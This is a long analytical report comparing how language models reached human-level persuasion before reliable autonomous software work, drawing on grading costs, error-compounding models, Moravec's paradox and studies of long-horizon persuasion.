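Barnes and Christiano were therefore right that immediate persuasion is easier to grade than work whose value takes years to appear. But developers trained agents mainly on programming, where automatic tests became an advantage once models could sometimes pass them. How hard tasks are to grade helps explain why agents improved slowly at first and later improved fastest at programming.

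Cheap grading explains less about why models were persuasive so early. Modest general fine-tuning, without any persuasion score, had been enough for models to write political messages as persuasive as human-written ones. Cheap grading would have made further training for persuasion possible, but the basic skill didn't depend on it.

### Model judges and simulated listeners

A developer could avoid paying for every chat by using a model to predict how people would respond. The clearest example is the reward model from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. At Barnes's rate of $20 an hour, the 56,283 conversations it was trained on would cost about $170,000. After training, it could score any number of candidate replies without further human responses.

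Using the judge to choose replies made open Llama models clearly more persuasive, so its scores tracked real attitude change to some extent. But it helped commercial models much less. A judge that recognizes a weak argument may be much less useful for choosing between two strong ones, which a developer would need to do to improve the best models.

A simulated listener goes further because it can hold a conversation. A language model plays a person with certain opinions, responds to each argument and states its view at the end. The persuader can practice whole conversations without waiting for a human to reply, including how to recover from an argument that fails. Barber and Denain found growing interest in environments where an agent deals with a user over several turns, though not specifically for persuasion.

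A simulated listener is hard to make realistic. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which runs a public collection of training environments, gave the example of training an agent to entertain viewers on the streaming site Twitch. According to TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub to make reinforcement learning accessible* (2025), he said this would require a realistic simulation of the audience's chat, which would require a model that could already imitate the audience. Using real people instead would be too slow for reinforcement learning.

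An unrealistic listener can be too hard to persuade. The target program in Moore and colleagues' game would have chosen o3's proposal far less often than real people did. That program was much simpler than a language model, but a persuader trained on it would have learned to ask careful questions that aren't needed to persuade most people.

A simulated listener built from an ordinary assistant might instead be too easy to persuade. Many assistants drop a correct answer when a user objects, so a persuader could learn that repeating an objection works. Training would make this worse over time, because it favors whatever the listener overrates, just as it favors using leaked answers in a badly built coding task.

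Developers can check for errors in a simulated listener by testing the trained model on real people. About 500 conversations, costing $1,700 in pay, would usually be enough to confirm a 5-point improvement over the previous version. Confirming a 1-point improvement would take about 12,600 conversations and $42,000, so small errors could easily go unnoticed.

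## Why do errors ruin long tasks but not persuasive messages?

An error can ruin a long task because later steps depend on earlier ones, whereas a persuasive message with a weak claim usually loses little more than what that claim would have added. This difference probably limited early agents, but the limit isn't fixed, because agents can notice and repair their mistakes.

### Chained steps and separate claims

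Suppose a task has n steps, all of them have to succeed, and each succeeds with probability p whatever happened before. Two steps both succeed with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and all n with

P(success) = p^n

At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 200 steps 13% of the time.

The effect of a persuasive message is closer to the sum of its claims' effects. If ten claims matter equally and each has a 90% chance of persuading the reader, the message has nine tenths of its full effect on average. A task with ten steps that must all succeed, each with the same 90% chance, succeeds only 35% of the time. With a hundred claims, the message's average effect is still nine tenths, but a hundred-step task almost never succeeds.

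Adding arguments can even make a message more persuasive. If one good argument is enough to win someone over, ten independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of doing so will together succeed about 65% of the time.

Part of the contrast comes from how researchers score the two tasks. A partly successful conversation still adds to a persuader's average, but an agent that repairs nine of a program's ten faults usually scores zero. The zero is often realistic, since a program with one serious fault may not run.

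### What a weak or false claim costs

The best evidence that a message can lose claims and still persuade comes from Hackenburg and colleagues. When they slowed down an AI, it made about a third as many checkable claims but was only about 30% less persuasive. If its effect were proportional to the number of claims, it would have been about two thirds less persuasive. The slower pace may have mattered too, but losing most of the claims clearly didn't ruin the message.

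False claims could do more damage than missing ones, because a listener who catches one falsehood might dismiss the whole message. A single error could then ruin the message, as it can a long task, but only if the listener notices it. If a fifth of the claims are false and the listener catches one in 20 of those, each claim has a 1% chance of ruining the message, and a ten-claim message avoids dismissal about 90% of the time.

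Participants in the 2026 experiments seem to have caught few false claims, since inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with attitude change as accurate ones. Most people can't check a statistic about prison sentences during a 14-minute chat. On a computer, by contrast, a command with the wrong file name fails whether or not anyone notices the error.

Some errors do ruin a persuasive message, such as arguing for the wrong side. People can also lose trust in a persuader over repeated contact, as they did in the quiz study when Claude argued for wrong answers. But within one conversation, a persuader can usually drop a failed argument and try another.

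### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding formula to METR's time horizons. He treated each minute of a task, measured in human working time, as a step with the same chance of failure. If h is the task length at which success falls to one half, then success on a task of length t is

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and h is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

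The model also predicts how long a task can be at any required success rate s:

t = h × ln(s) / ln(0.5)

The half-life model predicts 80% success on tasks of about 8.7 hours and 99% success on tasks of about 23 minutes if the half-life is 27 hours, which is the 50% horizon of the best public models in November 2026. These success rates are predictions rather than measurements.

Ord found that the curve, which has one adjustable number, fit METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the simpler curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

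### How well the model fits newer results

The half-life model fits newer agents less well. It predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but METR estimated a little over one hour. Some of the gap may come from the curve METR chose. METR calculates that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be over a quarter of its 50% horizon, close to the one-third that the half-life model predicts.

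Ord himself gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites an analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. The risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. Compared with the half-life model, a k of 0.6 means more failures on short tasks and more successes on very long ones.

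The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. The table gives three curves that all pass through 50% success at 27 hours. Their shapes come from earlier models, so the figures show how much the curves differ and don't measure any agent's performance.

| Curve | Task length at 80% success | Task length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Weibull, with k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |
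| METR's curve, with β = 0.8 | 4.8 hours | 5 minutes |

The failure rate across a set of tasks can decline over time even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 16 hours. The risk of failure is constant within each task, but across the whole set, 27% of attempts fail in the first hour, 20% of the remainder in the second and 14% in the third. The rate declines because attempts at the harder tasks tend to fail early, leaving mostly easier tasks in the later hours.

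In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that METR's success curves can't distinguish this mixture from a risk that really falls, or even from one that rises. He suggests using repeated attempts instead. Under a constant risk, an agent should succeed in both of two attempts at a task about as often as it would succeed once at a task twice as long. The leading models in METR's newer data typically succeeded in both attempts as often as they would succeed once at a task 1.4 times as long. Paired successes were therefore more common than a constant risk predicts, which suggests that the risk rises during a task.

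The evidence for a rising risk is fragile. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the results were unclear for all ten leading models. The calculation also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, which METR's data can't confirm. Difficulty might grow faster for agents than for people.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Experiments that follow a single task step by step provide more direct evidence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models didn't have to plan anything or recall any facts, so nearly every error was a failure to carry out known instructions.

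All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of this group, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may treat a record full of mistakes as a pattern to continue. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean, but they still got worse when it contained errors.

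Reasoning removed the effect in this test. Qwen3 models that worked through each turn before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to pursue the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Or they may have ignored their old answers, since their written reasoning didn't refer to them and the software had removed the reasoning from earlier turns. Telling models to check their previous answers didn't solve the problem.

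Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in one reply. DeepSeek-V3, despite its 670 billion parameters, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without reasoning. When models used reasoning, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers at 80% accuracy or better, and Claude 4 Sonnet added 432. By the compounding formula, that means about 99.99% accuracy per step for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet, so a difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point let GPT-5 complete a task five times as long.

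Similar failures occur in real work, which is much more complex than adding numbers. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed agent runs and judged that errors building on earlier errors contributed to roughly 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the test. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes agents built on small models that repeat a command they have just seen fail.

Mittal (2026) also found in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that accuracy fell during a run, from 58% of steps in the first third to 44% in the last. The tests covered nine models, most of them old by 2026. In one test, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting them one at a time. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with four links, but it succeeded only 67% of the time with eight and 27% with 16. If the error rate had been constant, 67% with eight links would have meant 45% with 16. The compounding formula still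 fit the results better than two simple alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, so it can be a useful approximation even when the error rate isn't constant.

### Errors that agents repair

The formula p^n treats every error as final. If an agent makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors, the formula becomes

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps completes a 100-step task 37% of the time if it repairs none of its errors, 61% if it repairs half, and 90% if it repairs nine tenths. Repairing half the errors doubles the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. This assumes that a repaired error leaves no lasting damage.

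Agents repair about half of their errors in practice. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 runs of agents using websites and office software, and identified 1,403 errors. The agents fixed 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. That improvement would raise success over 100 steps from 58% to 71% in the formula above, with the same 1% error rate.

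Partial repair didn't seem to help. Agents that fixed every error completed the task 60.0% of the time, compared with 20.6% for those that fixed none and 18.0% for those that fixed only some. This pattern fits tasks whose steps depend on each other, because one remaining error can ruin the result. But easier tasks probably have errors that are easier to fix, so the comparison doesn't measure how much repair contributes.

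Whether an agent corrects an error depends partly on where the error appears. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models rarely corrected a false statement in their own reasoning, but often corrected it when the same words appeared as a message from a user or a tool. The models could recognize the mistake, so the failure wasn't simply a lack of knowledge.

Removing errors from the record worked in the addition task, but real agents also change things outside the conversation, and editing the record doesn't undo those changes. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents that had entered a wrong value while filling in a plan, such as a week of meals, and had another model take over. The new model got 66% of its next targets right when a note identified the mistake and gave the correct value, compared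 with 51% when the note contained no useful information.

In other runs, they rewrote the record so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value, although the plan still contained the wrong one. Accuracy fell from 50% with the original record to 44%. An agent can't repair a mistake that doesn't appear in its record. A persuader has less to repair, because the next argument usually doesn't depend on a weak one before it.

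### LeCun's argument against language models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the compounding formula to argue that language models could never be reliable. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2024 lecture at Harvard, he assumed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. He called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

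The algebra is correct (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*), but the conclusion follows only if errors are independent and cannot be undone. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence was a strong assumption. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of the argument, which assumes that later tokens never bring an answer closer to the correct one. That assumption is reasonable when an answer is compared word by word with a reference text, but wrong for a repaired program, which works even though the agent's record still contains the original mistake.

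Tokens also differ greatly in importance. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context, and it proposes separate error rates for these key tokens and the rest. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carry a 1% risk of error and the others carry none, the answer is correct 40% of the time. If all 1,000 carry that risk, it is correct 0.004% of the time. The paper also suggests that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, but it doesn't fit its formula to data.

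Agents' results are the strongest evidence against a general limit. Ord guessed in another paper that OpenAI's o3 needed about a million tokens for tasks it could complete roughly half the time. On LeCun's formula, that would require fewer than one fatal error per million tokens. Either such errors are extremely rare or models recover from most of them, and both possibilities contradict the claim that the problem is unfixable. Agents still write one token at a time, and they have since progressed to tasks that take people 27 hours.

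The argument also concerns only how well a model carries out a plan. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that a model could learn a good plan and still make mistakes following it. Sinha and colleagues' addition task was an example, since the models were given the whole procedure.

The same formula helps explain why agents improved so quickly. At 99% reliability per step, an agent has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. For a message made of separate claims, the same improvement raises the expected effect only from 99% of the maximum to 99.9%. Small gains in reliability therefore helped autonomous work far more than persuasion, but only after models were reliable enough to make long tasks possible.

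## Does Moravec's paradox explain the pattern?

Moravec's paradox helps explain why chatbots arrived before household robots, but it explains little about why persuasion arrived before autonomous software work. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. The same contrast might explain why language models learned to argue before they could carry out long tasks, if persuading someone is like playing checkers and carrying out a long task is like moving around.

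### Moravec's evidence and explanation

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) recounts how researchers discovered the contrast. By 1965, programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as first-year college students. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected their programs to cameras and robot arms. The best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

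By Moravec's rough estimate, an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense.

Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. Human ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection made their brains very good at both. People overlook this skill because everyone has it and it takes no effort. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so the brain does it inefficiently and it feels hard. Moravec called abstract thought "the thinnest veneer of human thought", in a passage quoted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Narayanan, 2026).

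The most developed recent defense is Erdil's (2024) *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an Epoch AI essay that he describes as speculative. He adds that a skill's age alone isn't enough, because selection must also have rewarded getting better at it. Basic communication is old, for example, but being good at it brings little advantage when everyone else is bad at it.

Erdil also works out what evolution could have improved. He estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information and the brain's connections about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Natural selection therefore could only have shaped the brain's structure, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and can't have encoded a skill such as catching a ball directly. On this account, a highly evolved skill is one that people learn well from limited experience, and a machine with a worse way of learning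 might catch up by using more data.

### The extension to language models

Applied to persuasion and autonomous work, the argument has three premises:

1. The longer and harder natural selection has worked on a skill, the harder that skill is to reproduce in a machine.
2. Language and argument are recent, so machines should find them easy.
3. Pursuing a goal through many steps in a changing world is old, so machines should find it hard.

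Together they imply that models should become persuasive before they can work alone. Erdil makes part of this argument when he writes that language is a new skill in evolutionary terms, so it's no surprise that fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots. But he compares chatbots with robots, whereas the agents that lagged behind persuasion were writing software.

### Whether argument is recent

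Argument is probably recent by Moravec's standard, but natural selection may still have strongly favored skill at it. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, propose that reasoning evolved mainly to produce persuasive arguments and to evaluate those of others. They find no evidence of reasoning in other animals or in children too young to speak. People do poorly on standard logic tests but argue skillfully when the same problems come up in a debate. If the theory is right, argument is one of the few kinds of abstract thought that selection favored, so it should be harder for machines than mathematics is.

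A persuader also has to overcome the listener's defenses. Mercier and Sperber argue that communication would break down if listeners couldn't protect themselves against liars, and that people therefore evolved ways to judge both speakers and messages. Even three-year-olds adjust their trust to a speaker's competence in simple ways, and between the ages of three and six, children learn to distrust speakers with bad intentions.

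Other social skills may be even older. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) lists socializing and recognizing emotions, along with grasping objects, as things that people do easily but machines can do only with intense computation. On that version of the paradox, machines should have learned to persuade late.

A defender could reply that a typed chat lets a model avoid the older social skills. According to Mercier and Sperber, a speaker whose claim meets doubt can either establish personal authority or argue from premises the listener already accepts. A stranger in a chat has little authority, so argument matters more, and a language model has a huge supply of premises. This fits the finding that models' persuasive effect rose with the number of checkable claims. It could also explain why false claims worked about as well as true ones, since listeners check new information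 against what they already believe, and a plausible invented statistic can pass that check.

The reply makes it easier to treat persuasion as a recent skill. But on this account, the model succeeds because of the facts it absorbed from text, so the age of the skill explains little of its success.

### Whether autonomous work is old

METR first measured agents' time horizons on programming, where agents later improved fastest. Programming is younger than many living people, so the premise that autonomous work is an old skill is false for the tasks that established the gap.

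In December 2024, Erdil used his version of the paradox to predict that software engineering would be among the jobs AI automates early, because it is new, has no direct effect on survival and has left abundant training data on sites such as GitHub. He put mathematics, scientific research and parts of management in the same group, and plumbing, surgery and car repair among the jobs that would resist longer. The forecast about programming has held up well, but it also means that something other than the paradox must explain why early agents had trouble with software.

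If a recent task counts as old whenever some part of it is old, Moravec's paradox is compatible with models learning either programming or persuasion first. Programming is new but arguably depends on old abilities, such as keeping a goal in mind, noticing surprises and remembering what has already failed, all of which an animal does when tracking prey. Persuasion also depends on old abilities, such as reading emotions and deciding whom to trust.

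The speed of progress also counts against this reply. Agents' time horizons grew from minutes to more than a day in two and a half years, which would be surprising if persistence were hard to reproduce because evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years on it.

The paradox is a better fit for early agents' trouble with clicking through software on a screen, because seeing and pointing are much closer to what Moravec had in mind. But METR's main tasks hardly involve either.

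### Whether a skill's age predicts its difficulty

Critics doubt that tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for computers, and vice versa. Narayanan points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers rarely discuss either kind, because the easy ones are dull and the hard ones seem hopeless.

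That selection alone could create the paradox. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 easy for both people and machines, 25 hard for both, 25 easy only for people and 25 easy only for machines. Across all 100, a task's difficulty for people does not predict its difficulty for machines. But if researchers discuss only the 50 tasks on which people and machines differ, every task that is hard for people will be easy for machines.

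A forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, makes a similar criticism but accepts a weaker claim, that something easy for people won't necessarily be easy for computers. Erdil partly agrees, calling the correlation between human and machine difficulty weak at best but rejecting the view that the two are unrelated. Morris and colleagues cite a study of knowledge workers in which how difficult people thought a task was did not correlate with whether AI could do it. Narayanan's objection also applies to the comparison between persuasion and autonomous work, which involves only two skills that attracted attention because models performed so differently at them.

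Erdil uses variation between people to estimate how far evolution has optimized a skill, without needing to know the skill's history. Selection leaves little variation in abilities that matter for survival, so a wide gap between the best people and the median person, after equal training, suggests that evolution has neglected the skill. AI should learn such skills early. He believes genetic differences could easily make some people ten times as productive as others in mathematical research, and he considers the differences between software engineers substantial.

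By this measure, persuasion shouldn't have come before programming. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the best individual persuader moved opinions only about twice as far as the average crowd worker did. In the NanoGPT speedrun, about a quarter of the contributors produced 90% of the total speedup. The comparison is loose because the two results use different units and neither controls for participants' training, but it doesn't support the idea that evolution optimized persuasion less than programming.

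Difficulty also depends on how engineers build the machine. Arithmetic was Moravec's clearest example of an easy task for computers, but Morris and colleagues note that GPT-3 was unreliable at simple sums even though it handled complex language tasks. The Yale Review describes a 2025 test in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, for instance that some of the kiwis a boy picked were small. Every model they tested did substantially worse. Both versions of a problem require equally recent skills, so evolutionary age can't explain the difference.

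Moravec's paradox also can't explain why gaps between abilities close, because the evolutionary age of an ability is fixed. In Morris and colleagues' example, Gemini's visual reasoning caught up considerably with its mathematics in one model generation.

### What happened to robots

Even in robotics, the paradox is a poor guide to when progress will come. Narayanan gives the example of computer vision, once a standard illustration of the paradox. Recognizing objects is a skill that evolved long ago, but machines got much better at it around 2012, once researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips. The main ideas dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared. Moravec himself didn't think the gap was permanent, since he expected computers to be powerful enough to match human perception in less than fifty years.

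In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, such as opening doors and handling laundry, and expected them to take years. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model that had already been trained on a wide range of robot behavior, using under nine hours of data for most tasks. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. An ordinary vision and language model that got the same fine-tuning, but not the earlier robot training, succeeded at none of the tasks. The tasks were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the earlier training data, not from how long ago the skills evolved.

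Robots remain far behind software agents, however. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) writes that nearly all visible AI progress is in work done inside a computer, and warns that demonstration videos may hide many failures. Some obstacles are mechanical. A human hand has roughly 17,000 touch sensors, and no robot hand matches its combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Physical Intelligence's robot was physically unable to do two of Holson's hardest tasks, in one case because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve.

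Walking is an especially useful case because it is an evolutionarily old skill but easy to simulate. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, reports that the startup Figure trained a virtual robot to walk, simulating years of practice in a few hours. The company said the trained model then worked on a real robot without changes. The method works less well for many other physical tasks, and Lee thinks a similar gap between training and reality explains why AI has transformed programming and mathematics but not law or sales.

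### What the paradox adds to data and feedback

The table compares the ages of four skills with the data and feedback available for training them. The ages follow Moravec's reasoning and are only approximate.

| Skill | Evolutionary age | Data and feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing in text | Recent | Abundant text, full of usable facts | Models matched people early |
| Repairing software alone | Very recent | Few action traces, but automatic tests | Weak at first, then very fast progress |
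| Walking | Ancient | Cheap practice in simulation | A robot learned it quickly |
| Household chores | Ancient | Little data until companies recorded it | About half of attempts succeeded after robot training |

A skill's evolutionary age doesn't explain why agents were weak at software at first or why success at walking came quickly. The availability of data and feedback fits all four rows, though four hand-picked examples can't establish a general rule.

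Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to separate the two explanations across the whole US labor market. Three language models scored about 19,000 work tasks on four factors, including how abundant the training data is and how much human performance varies. Erdil uses variation in performance as a stand-in for evolutionary history. Schaal then compared the scores with an earlier index of how much GPT-4 could speed up each occupation. A one-point rise in the earlier index went with a 0.74-point rise in data abundance but only a 0.18-point rise in performance variation, with eight other measures held constant.

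This suggests that data matters more, but the evidence is weak. The scores are language models' ratings of tasks, not measurements of what AI can do, and Schaal acknowledges that examples in the instructions may have influenced them.

Evolution may still explain why some data is missing. Physical Intelligence points out that nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. Skills that feel effortless leave few written records, so a model trained on text learns little about them. This helps explain the difficulties with robots, but it applies much less to software. Programmers work consciously and can explain most of what they do. Step-by-step records of their work are scarce mainly because few people had a reason to make them.

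The two explanations make opposite predictions about skills that are evolutionarily recent but hard to grade. Judging philosophical arguments is highly abstract, so by Moravec's reasoning it should be easy for machines. Narayanan suggests that a lack of verifiers may limit AI reasoning, since nobody can give a model immediate and accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments the way a program can on chess moves. In METR's tests of November 2026, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they usually matched or beat skilled people at coding.

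## Is the real divide between short tasks and long ones?

Task length explains part of the gap between persuasion and autonomous work, since most persuasion experiments last minutes and the agent tests that made models look weak last hours. But models still seem to have reached human level sooner at persuasion when both kinds of task take about the same time. If only length mattered, models should have managed a ten-minute repair as early as a ten-minute argument, and a month-long campaign to win someone over should be about as hard for them as a month-long engineering project.

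### Short software tasks

METR's success curve allows a rough comparison on short tasks. The table applies the curve to three models and to METR's contractors, counting the contractors' failures. Fourteen minutes is the median length of the persuasive chats that Hackenburg and colleagues ran. The models' figures assume that their success falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did (β of 0.8).

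| | Release | 5-minute tasks | 14-minute tasks | 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 54% | 34% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 88% | 76% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 93% | 86% | 27% |
| METR's contractors | | 84% | 74% | 29% |

Llama 3.1, which tied with experienced debaters, came out in July 2024. GPT-4o would then have completed fewer than half as many 14-minute software tasks as the contractors did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the contractors on tasks of that length seven months after Llama 3.1 came out, and GPT-5 roughly matched them on eight-hour tasks after 13 months. On these figures, task length accounts for about six months of the 13-month delay, and the other seven need a different explanation.

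The dates are approximate, because an earlier model might also have tied with the debaters, and METR's contractors may have given up too easily.

### Persuasion over a week or a year

Romance scams take weeks of persuasion, in which a scammer builds affection by text message before steering the victim toward a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) imitated the trust-building stage with 22 volunteers, who each texted with two partners for seven days. One partner was a university employee and the other was an AI, but the volunteers believed both were people. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded 46% of the time and the humans 18%, a difference of about six volunteers. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

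The AI did less planning than this suggests. The researchers had used scammers' playbooks to prepare an agenda for the week. Each morning, their software gave the model that day's goals, summaries of the previous days and the last 20 messages. The comparison was also uneven, because the AI recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle app. The human partners had six hours of training, far less practice than a working scammer gets.

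The week also involved little working time. Volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, or at least an hour and three quarters over the week. METR measures a task's length by working time, so by its standard this was roughly a two-hour task.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of the AI's messages. On METR's curve, that model has a 39% chance of success on software tasks of an hour and three quarters, compared with 49% for the contractors. So at a similar task length, it was somewhat worse than people at software but better at winning trust. One reason may be that a clumsy message one day rarely ruins the next day's conversation.

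Real scam operations use AI for short pieces of this work. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024 into 2025, and all of them said workers used ChatGPT daily. Routine uses included translating messages and drafting replies. None of the insiders described a model running the whole trust-building stage alone. Trafficked workers were still cheaper, which was the main reason. Senior specialists handle the final stage, when the victim hands over money, because a mistake there can waste weeks of preparation, just as one error in a long software task can ruin all the work before it.

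In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both human and AI callers to collect debts. For small debts assigned permanently to AI callers, the lender had recovered 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount after a month than it did with human callers, and about 5 points less after a year. The gap narrowed partly because the AI kept calling almost twice a day after the human callers had eased off.

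In a randomized experiment at the same company, human callers took over from the AI on the sixth day. They soon made up most of the difference, but a gap of about 0.8 points remained at day 30 and barely shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had first heard from an AI were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments.

These callers, which the company introduced in 2018, were much simpler than current language models. They sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script in an obviously synthetic voice. The results therefore can't show how much money a modern model would collect, but they do show that a persuader can damage a relationship in ways that a rating taken right after a chat would miss.

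The table below puts this evidence beside the results for autonomous work.

| Length | Persuasion | Autonomous work |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | AI ahead of debaters and canvassers in the chats run by Hackenburg and colleagues | GPT-5 ahead of METR's contractors on its fitted curve |
| Days or longer | AI ahead of briefly trained people in the week of texting run by Gressel and colleagues; scripted callers behind human debt collectors for a year in the study by Choi and colleagues | Best public models complete about half of software tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, but METR's staff judged none of their designs for new AI tests useful |

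The evidence on long persuasion is the weakest of the four, because neither study let a current model choose its own strategy over weeks. A fair comparison to a 27-hour programming job would be a month of fundraising in which the model decides whom to approach, when to ask and what to do after a refusal. The donation experiment with professional canvassers tested only a single chat.

### The missing effects outside studies

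In November 2026, Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in elections and on social media, where they might be expected to appear, and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for that year's American midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence described five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many got no replies from others, so they used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

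The election result is weak evidence because many other things influence voters and an ad can't answer objections. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages in the large British experiments of 2025. The influence operations are an incomplete sample, because OpenAI could report only the ones it had caught.

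Linch had reached a similar conclusion in October, before the midterms, using a broad definition of persuasion that includes shaping what large groups believe. Linch places current AI between the median person and the median professional, on a scale that extends past the best humans to superhuman ability. Controlled experiments suggest a higher ranking. In one, GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. But Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion is visible in the world.

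The judgment depends partly on what counts as persuasion. A model can be better than any canvasser once a conversation starts and still be a mediocre campaigner if it can't get people to talk. Tadepalli points out that a canvasser first has to stop people from closing the door. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, likewise says that being persuasive is the easy part and getting attention is the hard part.

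Campaign costs support them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Simon reports the paper's estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A model writes its side of a conversation for almost nothing, so if persuasive words were the main expense, the saving would be much larger than a quarter to a half.

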